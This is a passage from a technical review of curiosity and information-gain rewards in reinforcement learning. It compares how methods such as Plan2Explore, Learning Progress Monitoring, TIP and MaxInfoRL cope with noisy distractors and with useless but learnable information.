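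In Joseph and colleagues' AntMaze tests, Conditional Information Gain kept nearly all of its coverage of the maze when the walls changed colour, but Plan2Explore lost some. Plan2Explore's drop in coverage contradicts their claim that both ensemble rewards are "immune to the distractor by construction" because disagreement vanishes for randomness that no model can predict. The agent with a prediction-error reward had covered about as much of the clean maze as Plan2Explore, but with the distractor it stayed close to its starting point. APT, E3B and random network distillation also stayed there, but they had made little progress in the clean maze either, so their results don't show how noise affects them.

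Plan2Explore probably lost partly because the distractor was hard to avoid. The noisy version of AntMaze has the same actions as the clean one, which are the eight controls for the robot's legs. One of these controls must therefore trigger the colour changes, so the agent probably changed the colours just by walking normally.

Once the walls change colour, the new colours also become part of the input from which the ensemble predicts the next step. The networks therefore keep receiving combinations of colours they have never seen, and they can disagree about what happens next even if they have all learned that the colours are random. The argument that disagreement vanishes assumes that the agent can return to the same state and try the same action again.

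It would not have been enough for disagreement about the noise to fade over time, because all the agents in this comparison rescale their rewards during training, as VIME does. That disagreement has to shrink faster than disagreement about places worth exploring.

### Why the redundancy correction might help

Conditional Information Gain trains the same kind of ensemble as Plan2Explore in the same way, so its greater resistance to noise must come from how it computes the reward or from the data that the agent then collects. Its noise floor doesn't obviously explain the difference, because it is a single number averaged over all training transitions and so is the same whether or not a step changes the colours.

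The correction for redundancy is a better candidate. Suppose an agent is comparing two plans of 15 steps, with a noise floor of 1:

- In the first plan, it triggers the television at every step. The ensemble members have a leftover disagreement of 0.5 each time, and their predictions deviate in the same way at every step.
- In the second plan, it walks through familiar territory and reaches three unfamiliar places, with a disagreement of 2 at each. The deviations at the three places are unrelated.

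| Reward | Television | Unfamiliar places |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of disagreements, as in Plan2Explore | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Noise floor and logarithm only | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Full Conditional Information Gain | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Only the full reward favours the unfamiliar places, because it counts the 15 disagreements about the television as largely the same gap in knowledge. The logarithm alone shifts the reward further towards the television, since it reduces large disagreements proportionally more than small ones. This account is untested, because Joseph and colleagues report no experiment that removes the correction while a distractor is present. It also assumes that the members deviate in a similar way each time, which the changing colours might prevent.

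Two of the results are hard to explain. The first is that E3B × P2E failed in all three noisy grid worlds. This agent multiplies Plan2Explore's disagreement by a bonus for states unlike those earlier in the episode, so if the disagreement about random colours had vanished, the product would have vanished too. The ensemble may therefore have kept some disagreement about the noise, which the bonus then amplified. But noise may not be the only cause, because the combined reward had also done worse than Plan2Explore in two of the three clean grid worlds.

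The second is that the same combined reward did better on the noisy Puzzle 3×3 than on the clean one, and had the highest coverage of any method on the noisy version. Joseph and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. The distractor may have helped by accident, because an agent seeking new colours has to press the centre button, and pressing buttons leads to new configurations, which the experiment measures. With five seeds, the result could also be due to chance. Conditional Information Gain, Plan2Explore and random network distillation all kept most of their coverage on this task, while APT and the prediction-error agent lost a moderate amount.

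### Subtracting the predicted noise

Aleatoric Mapping Agents, the method Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed in 2022, need only one world model. The model predicts the next state and also how far off this prediction will be because of noise. The agent's reward is the squared error minus the predicted noise:

r = ‖s′ − μ(s, a)‖² − λ Σ(s, a)

Here μ is the predicted next state, Σ is the predicted noise variance, and λ sets how much of that variance to subtract. If a television has a noise variance of 100, a fully trained model predicts that variance, so with λ = 1 the average reward is zero. A plain prediction-error reward would stay at an average of 100.

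The subtraction works only as well as the estimate of the noise. If the model still estimates the television's variance as 2, the agent receives an average reward of 98 for watching it. Overestimating the noise can suppress useful curiosity. Suppose a place has no noise, but the model's predictions there are off by 3, a squared error of 9. A model that estimates variance from its own errors may attribute all 9 to noise, and the agent has no reason to collect the data that would correct the mistake. An ensemble can avoid this problem if its members make different mistakes.

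### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Hou and colleagues return to Schmidhuber's idea from 1991 of rewarding an agent for improvements in its world model. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. The first is the world model, which predicts the next observation. The second, the error model, predicts how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update. After each transition, the agent receives

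r = (expected log error before the update) − (actual log error now)

where the error is the mean squared error over all the numbers in the observation. If an update halves the error on some transition, the reward there averages ln 2, or 0.69. On a coin flip that the model already predicts as well as possible, the squared error is 0.25 before and after, so the reward is zero.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on relative improvement. If the world model's error on a noise-free transition falls by 10% at every update, the reward stays at 0.105 per visit, even when the error has become too small to matter. The reward fades only when the percentage drop in error shrinks.

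Hou and colleagues' theorem shows that their reward is at least the information gain divided by a constant c and that, under an extra condition, each is zero exactly when the other is. This doesn't prove their claim that the reward rises and falls with information gain. With c = 1, two transitions with information gains of 0.1 and 0.5 nats could have rewards of 2 and 0.6, which satisfy the theorem but rank the transitions in the wrong order. The lower bound also doesn't protect an agent from noise, because the reward can be large when the information gain is small. The theorem rules this out only when the gain is exactly zero.

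The theorem also concerns a slightly different reward from the one the method uses. The proof averages the expected earlier error over all the parameter settings that the agent thought possible, while the method keeps one world model and averages its errors over recent transitions. Hou and colleagues argue that without an average, the reward could be negative even when the agent has learned something. The reward their method uses can be negative too, because an unusually noisy observation produces a larger error than the error model predicted.

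Research on people inspired this approach. Hou and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues as showing that people monitor their own learning progress while they explore, and prefer to observe what teaches them most. Someone who explores this way should lose interest in a random process, since watching it teaches them nothing. This makes learning progress a plausible signal, but whether it works in an artificial agent depends on how accurately the agent can measure it.

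### Learning progress against an ensemble

Hou and colleagues argue that methods that estimate uncertainty eventually escape a noisy television, but only after wasting a lot of data. They support this with several experiments that use the variance reward of Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta as the ensemble baseline.

The first experiment uses MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and has no agent making choices. One transition always leads from an image of a 0 to the same image. The other leads from an image of a 1 to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. Over five runs, the reward for learning progress was similar for both transitions from the beginning and reached zero after about 150 training steps. The reward of Aleatoric Mapping Agents took about 400 steps to reach zero and was higher for the random transition until then, so an agent would have preferred that transition. A third method,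 EDT, rewards observations that are far from everything earlier in the episode, and its reward stayed higher for the random transition. The experiment did not include an ensemble, so it doesn't support the claim that ensembles are slow.

The second experiment used a simulated maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit, which the agent saw through camera images of 160 × 120 pixels. It had ten seeds and three conditions. The first had no noise. In the second, one wall of the middle room showed random pixels at every step. In the third, choosing to stand idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph.

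Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the random photographs, the best result in both cases. Its average over all three conditions was 1,347.6, 95.3 more than the next-best method. That average implies about 1,269 places in the clean maze, slightly fewer than EDT's 1,276, although Hou and colleagues write that their method came first in every condition. Their agent also explored more with noise than without, which is odd. Either the noise helped, or results vary enough between runs that a lead of 95 places means little. Hou and colleagues report that all the other methods, including the ensemble, did significantly worse with noise, especially with the photographs, but they show the ensemble's results only as a curve.

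The third experiment, which gives exact figures for the ensemble, uses another version of Mountain Car with an extra component in each action. If that component is above zero, the car freezes and the agent receives random numbers instead of its position and speed. The table shows the share of 100 regions of the state space that each agent visited, with five seeds.

| Reward | No noise (%) | With noise (%) | Relative loss (%) |
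|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble variance | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 33.1 |
| EDT (distance from earlier observations) | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 | 34.9 |
| EME (distance between successive states) | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 | 63.6 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 | 38.5 |
| Aleatoric Mapping Agents | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 | 60.0 |
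| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 | 85.9 |

The ensemble lost a third of its coverage, which is the clearest evidence that noise can hurt ensemble disagreement. But it doesn't show that learning progress is the better reward. With noise, the two differ by six percentage points, and if the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about seven points. Without noise, the ensemble was ahead by almost 15 points, which is well outside the error. Learning Progress Monitoring has the smallest relative loss partly because it started from a lower level.

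Aleatoric Mapping Agents had the lowest coverage even without noise. One would expect this if the model counted its own errors as noise and subtracted real novelty from the reward, but Hou and colleagues did not check whether it did. They also designed a competing method and may not have found the best settings for Aleatoric Mapping Agents.

The Atari experiment combined curiosity with the usual game score. Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to three games, and in the noisy versions an idle action showed the agent a random photograph. They report averages over 128 seeds. With the photographs, Learning Progress Monitoring's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. It was the best method in four of the six combinations of game and condition. EME, the best method on the clean version of Space Invaders, lost its entire score when the photographs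 were added. The ensemble also lost some of its score, but the paper again shows the amount only in a chart.

Hou and colleagues also tested their method without distractors. In Montezuma's Revenge, it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million. Their method's curiosity reward declined as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent entered an unseen area. In a small grid world with deadly lava, the method did about as well as a prediction-error reward.

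### What decides the outcome

The table compares how the ensemble rewards fared in the different tests.

| Test | What is random | What sets off the noise | Effect on the ensemble reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, Shyam and colleagues | Which of two states comes next | Being in the trap | Slower exploration |
| Mountain Car, Caron and colleagues | Small errors in the next state | Every move, more strongly in some places | No visible loss when the noise varied |
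| Grid worlds, *CIG* | Colours of the floor or an orb | The "drop" action | Still succeeded, unlike all rivals |
| AntMaze, *CIG* | Colours of the walls | One of the leg controls | Plan2Explore lost coverage, Conditional Information Gain almost none |
| Puzzle 3×3, *CIG* | Colours of the robot | Pressing the centre button | Small loss |
| Mountain Car, Hou and colleagues | The whole observation | An extra part of the action | Lost a third of its coverage |

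Noise that the agent triggers is usually more harmful than noise that is always there. In the three-room maze, for example, most methods did worst with the photographs. But the photographs also replaced the entire view, while the noisy wall filled only part of it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of control. What the agent gives up to trigger the noise may matter as much as whether it can trigger it. In the Mountain Car test by Hou and colleagues, the car can't move while the agent watches noise, so watching it directly reduces coverage. In the noisy Puzzle 3×3, the agent triggers the noise by pressing a button that is part of the puzzle, and most methods lost little.

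Small errors about noise can outweigh a large gap in the agent's knowledge if the noise affects many features. Plan2Explore averages disagreement over all the features it predicts, and there were 1,536 of them in the image-based tests by Joseph and colleagues. If random colours leave a disagreement of 0.01 in each feature, the average is 0.01. A real unknown that affects only three features, with a disagreement of 1 in each, gives an average of only 0.002.

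Extra dimensions can help Learning Progress Monitoring, because the method averages the error over the whole observation before taking the logarithm. With two independent Gaussian readings per observation, the log error varies between observations with a standard deviation of about 1.3, nearly twice the reward for halving the error. This may be one reason the method's results varied so much between runs in Mountain Car, where an observation has only two numbers. For an image with 57,600 independent values (160 × 120 pixels in three colours), the standard deviation is only about 0.006. Real photographs would have a standard deviation somewhere in between, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

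The ensemble's disagreement about a simple random process shrinks as the agent observes it more often, so noise should do the most harm in short experiments. MAX's slower progress in the chain fits this explanation, because the agent had only a few dozen episodes to cover the chain. Plan2Explore's loss in AntMaze fits it less well, since training lasted more than two million steps. A more plausible cause is that the colours kept giving the ensemble unfamiliar inputs. More data would fix this only if the networks learned to ignore the colours.

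Predicting features that leave out the noise would protect any of these rewards, but inverse-dynamics features include the noise when the agent's own action triggers it. In the Mountain Car test by Hou and colleagues, the prediction-error agent that used these features lost 86% of its coverage, more than any other method. The ensembles in the tests by Joseph and colleagues predict features from a world model that learns to reconstruct the whole image, so its training favours features that include the random colours too. None of the image-based tests compared the same ensemble reward on raw pixels and on learned features, a comparison that would show how much the choice of features matters.

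## Learnable but useless information, and the balance with a task

The distractors in those tests were random, so an agent with a better estimate of the information gain would have ignored them sooner. A better estimate does not help if the distractor contains information the agent can learn. Even a perfect Bayesian agent can spend its time learning useless facts, because expected information gain measures the amount of information regardless of its usefulness.

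### A film and a door

Suppose a screen plays a 1,000-frame film in a loop. Each frame has 100 pixels, and the agent initially thinks each pixel of each frame is equally likely to be black or white. The film never changes, so its pixels are parameters of the world model, and the agent can predict the whole loop after watching it once. A door elsewhere is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. If it is open, it gives the agent a shortcut to its goal.

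| Source | First observation (bits) | Total from 1,000 observations (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The film | 100 | 100,000 |
| Static, with an unknown bias for each pixel | 28 | about 440 |
| The door | 1 | 1 |

The film is a much bigger distraction than static. With a curiosity weight of 0.01, each new frame adds 1 to the agent's return, while delaying a goal worth 0.07 by one step lowers the return by less than 0.001. The agent therefore watches to the last frame, and if it has only 500 steps, it never tries the door. After the last frame, the film's reward drops to zero, as the theory predicts, but an environment may contain many films.

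The approximations don't remove the problem. With a five-member ensemble, a frame can score at most 2.3 bits, which is still more than the door's score. Rewards for learning progress have the same weakness, since the world model does improve as it learns the film.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove a related result for active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent scores actions by their expected reward plus the information they should yield. Their agent groups many raw observations into a few abstract states and is curious about which observations belong to which state. In the case they construct, it prefers a worse action because that action produces many distinct observations. Its regret, the return it loses compared with the best policy, grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, provided the world has at least 2K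 + 2 states.

### What counts as one unknown

Mutual information does not depend on how the parameters are expressed. An agent that stores the probability of a door opening as odds gets the same reward as one that stores it as a percentage. But the reward depends on which facts are separate unknowns in the model.

| What the model assumes | Total information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Every pixel of the film is a separate unknown | 100,000 |
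| The second half of the film is the first half in negative | 50,000 |
| The film is one of 16 that the agent already knows | 4 |
| Each of 50 doors has its own lock setting | 50 |
| All 50 doors share one lock setting | 1 |

The expected gain also depends on the prior. An agent that is 99% sure the door is locked expects to gain only 0.08 bits from trying it, even if an open door would change its whole plan. With a neural network, the designer usually picks a prior over weights for convenience, without choosing what it implies about things like doors and films.

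For continuous quantities, the reward also increases with precision, because each further decimal place the agent learns is worth 3.3 bits. Measuring a lamp's position to three more decimal places is therefore worth about ten times as much as finding out whether the door is open.

### Tasks the agent does not know yet

If the agent must later perform tasks that nobody has specified, it cannot assume the film is useless, because one of those tasks may depend on what frame 612 shows.

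Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, define better exploration without reference to a task. One policy explores better than another if a single procedure can turn its data into data like the other's in every possible world, without knowing which world is real, and no procedure can do the reverse. The better policy's data are then at least as useful for any later decision. Viteri and colleagues show that total undiscounted information gain rises with every such improvement if there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior gives each a positive probability.

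This supports information gain as a general-purpose reward, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should choose the film or the door. If the agent has to choose one permanently, neither set of data can replace the other, so the definition doesn't rank them, but information gain still does, by the number of bits.

The guarantee can also fail with infinitely many possible worlds. In an example from Viteri and colleagues, an alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect a display that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with the display and lose the answer for good. Under their prior, the agent eventually gains all 2 bits of available information either way, because it also learns from the alarm's silence. Undiscounted information gain therefore gives both choices the same value. But an agent that didn't inspect the display can't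 be certain at any finite time that a silent alarm will stay silent.

Kandemir and Çelikok also compare information gain with Bayes-UCBVI, a method that explores according to its uncertainty about the value of each action for the current goal. If an adversary chooses each new goal after seeing the agent's data, the regret of Bayes-UCBVI grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes, while the regret of an agent with a suitably scaled information bonus grows only with the square root of that number. If the goal is fixed, information gain has no advantage, and its guarantee is somewhat weaker. Older methods that bound the error in all the transition probabilities have the same advantage under changing goals.

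### How the environment changes the ranking

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six curiosity rewards in simulations of 135 classes of small artificial worlds, using agents that planned with a learned table of transition probabilities. On average, information gain was best for discovering all the states and for learning an accurate model. A novelty reward, which is higher for rarely visited states, was best for visiting states evenly.

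In one test, a task reward appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told its location. Agents that had sought information gain reached the reward fastest, as one would expect if their models were more accurate. When the location wasn't given, agents that sought novelty did best. Once an agent seeking information gain has nothing left to learn, every action has the same information gain, so it acts at random and may take a long time to find the new reward.

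Information gain did less well in worlds with a sink, a room that is easy to enter and hard to leave. In the main version, 50 extra one-way connections lead to the sink. Each is a separate unknown, so the agent is rewarded for trying them all, and each try sends it back to the sink. The agent can learn these connections, but doing so does little to help it see the rest of the world. Novelty-seeking agents discovered states faster in these worlds. In worlds with many branches, information-gain agents were faster, because novelty-seeking agents sometimes overlooked untried actions.

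A mixture of the two rewards, with half or three quarters of the weight on information gain, came close to the best result on nearly every measure. Mixing them is a simple way to protect against the weaknesses of each. However, Gruaz and colleagues measure information gain by how much each observation changes the estimated transition probabilities, as Storck and colleagues did in 1995, not by the change in a posterior over parameters.

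A reward for information gain also includes no penalty for danger. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested agents in a grid world with slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to learn how the ice behaved and slipped into the lava. Adding a reward for empowerment, the agent's control over what happens next, increased discoveries per death.

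Mantiuk and colleagues also report that a second agent, which learned from images, fixated on randomly moving walls. They conclude that information gain often fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. But this agent's reward measured changes in its beliefs about the current latent state, as Chakraborty's did, so the result is only weak evidence about information gain over parameters.

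### Information about the best route

An agent that already knows its task can look for information relevant to that task. Houlsby and colleagues' version of information gain required someone to choose the parameters of interest in advance. In *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, the task determines what is of interest. The agent knows the reward function but not the dynamics, so it doesn't know the optimal trajectory τ*, the sequence of states and actions that the best policy would produce. The method, Trajectory Information Planning (TIP), looks for the plan whose observations S′ would reveal most about τ*:

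I(S′; τ* | D) = H(S′ | D) − E[H(S′ | D, τ*)]

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what it would observe, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the optimal trajectory. To estimate the difference, TIP works as follows:

1. It draws several complete dynamics functions from the posterior.
2. It plans the best trajectory under each of them.
3. It adds each trajectory to the data as if the agent had really observed it, and calculates how much more certain the predictions for S′ become.
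4. It looks for the plan with the largest average reduction, takes the first action and plans again.

When exploration is over, the agent plans for the task reward alone.

TIP assigns no value to the film if it plays in a side room that no optimal route enters, but assigns one bit to the door because the best route depends on it. However, the optimal trajectory τ* consists of whole states, so if the screen is visible from the best route, the film's frames are part of τ* and the film becomes valuable again.

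TIP uses a Gaussian process because it needs the joint entropy of all the observations in a plan. With a Gaussian process, this entropy is a log determinant, which also accounts for overlap in the information from different steps. Computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, and TIP also has to plan under every sampled function. The tests used problems with at most ten state dimensions.

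Mehta and colleagues compared TIP with agents that used the same model and planner but different objectives. The table shows the median, over five seeds, of the number of samples needed to solve each task. The two plasma tasks are simplified control problems from nuclear fusion.

| Task | Information about τ* (TIP) | Information about all dynamics | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 46 |
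| Cart-pole | 131 | 161 | 201 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 276 | 76 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | >500 | >500 |
| Robot arm | 251 | >1,000 | 751 |

For plasma pressure and the robot arm, seeking information about all the dynamics was worse than not exploring deliberately. This is good evidence that seeking useless information interferes with learning a task, even without a distractor. TIP's world model was the most accurate at the points the planner used to control the system, but not at points chosen at random. An agent trained this way may therefore be poorly prepared for a different task.

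### What a fixed weight does

The more common approach is to keep the general reward and add it to the task reward with a fixed weight. The result depends on how fast the information gain fades.

Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a known reward of 0.5, or a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is better on average, but the agent has to learn its odds. About one time in six, the first ten gambles succeed at most four times. With exactly four successes and a uniform prior, the agent estimates the gamble's value at 0.417, and the expected information gain from another try is 0.040 nats. If the information gain has a weight of 1, the total is 0.457, which is less than 0.5, so the agent chooses the safe action. The safe action teaches it nothing new, so it never gambles again.

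Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this is a general problem. After N tries, the information gain is proportional to 1/N, but the error in the estimated value shrinks only as 1/√N. With any fixed weight, the bonus can therefore become too small while the agent is still wrong, and in some environments the regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. They instead use the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. In the example, the square root alone is 0.20, which raises the gamble's score to 0.617, so the agent tries it again.

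The convergence result from Caron and colleagues assumes that the posterior concentrates on the truth. It doesn't apply here because an agent that has given up on the gamble no longer collects the data needed for that to happen.

Estimation error can cause the opposite problem, in which the reward for noise never fades and eventually outweighs a distant goal. A smaller weight on the curiosity reward would make the noise less attractive, but the agent would also give up on the gamble sooner.

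Some designers lower the weight on a schedule. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), for example, lowers it linearly from one match to the next. This limits the damage from errors that persist, but the designer has to guess when the agent will have learned enough.

### MaxInfoRL

Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, adjust the weight during training instead. Their main method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. At each state, the new policy π maximises the average of

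Q(s, a) − α₁ log π(a | s) + α₂ I(s, a)

Q is the estimated return, including future bonuses. The second term rewards varied actions, and the third rewards information gain, estimated from an ensemble:

I(s, a) = Σⱼ log(1 + Vⱼ(s, a)/σ²)

Vⱼ is the variance of the members' predictions for dimension j of the next state, and σ² is the assumed noise variance. The sum also includes the members' predictions of the task reward, so the agent is curious about the task too. (For one Gaussian dimension, the formula gives twice the exact gain, a constant factor that the weight can absorb.)

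The algorithm sets α₂ using a second policy that slowly follows the current one. If expected information gain is lower under the current policy than under the slow one, α₂ rises, and if it is higher, α₂ falls. This avoids specifying a target number of bits, which would differ between tasks and change as the model learns. But the rule only compares two policies under the same ensemble, so it doesn't test whether the information is useful or even real. If an agent starts to leave a noisy screen while the ensemble's predictions about it still disagree, its expected information gain drops below that of the slow policy, and α₂ rises, which strengthens the incentive to stay.

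The theoretical guarantees are limited. Sukhija and colleagues prove that the policy updates converge to the best policy for the combined objective, which may not be the best policy for the task. Their regret bound is for a simpler variant in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly picks one option and has no states to plan through. This variant picks the most uncertain option with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise picks the option with the highest estimated reward. If that probability is t^(−1/3) at step t, the bound on total regret after T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3) for common kernels, so the average regret goes to zero. Unlike the agent with the gamble, this variant doesn't get stuck, because how often it explores doesn't depend on the size of the information gain. However, it relies on a fixed schedule, which the main method was designed to avoid.

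The experiments are more encouraging. With five seeds per task, MaxInfoRL matched or beat the other methods on the standard simulated control tasks in the main comparison. The clearest test added a penalty for large actions to three tasks, which encourages an agent to do nothing. SAC performed poorly, especially on two of them. EIPO, which also tunes the weight on its exploration reward, quickly reduced that weight to zero and stopped exploring. Agents that sought only information for the first quarter of training did better, but MaxInfoRL did best. It learned to swing up the pendulum within 10,000 steps.

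The same idea improved a learner that controls a simulated humanoid from camera images. The learner's returns were the highest that Sukhija and colleagues knew of for a method that doesn't plan with a model. The idea also worked with a bonus based on random network distillation, though less well on the tasks they tried, so part of the benefit comes from how the method balances the rewards rather than from information gain itself. The ensemble increased training time per 100,000 steps from 17 to 39 minutes in one implementation and from 5.6 to 7.3 minutes in another.

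None of these tests included a random distractor, and the method could be vulnerable to one because Sukhija and colleagues fix σ at 0.001 instead of learning it. Suppose the true noise in one dimension has a standard deviation of 0.1, and after 100 visits the members' predictions still have a variance of 0.0001. With the correct σ, the formula gives an information gain of 0.01 nats. With σ = 0.001, it gives 4.6 nats, and would still give about 0.7 after 10,000 visits. The method also rescales the information gain during training, which carries the same risk as in VIME.
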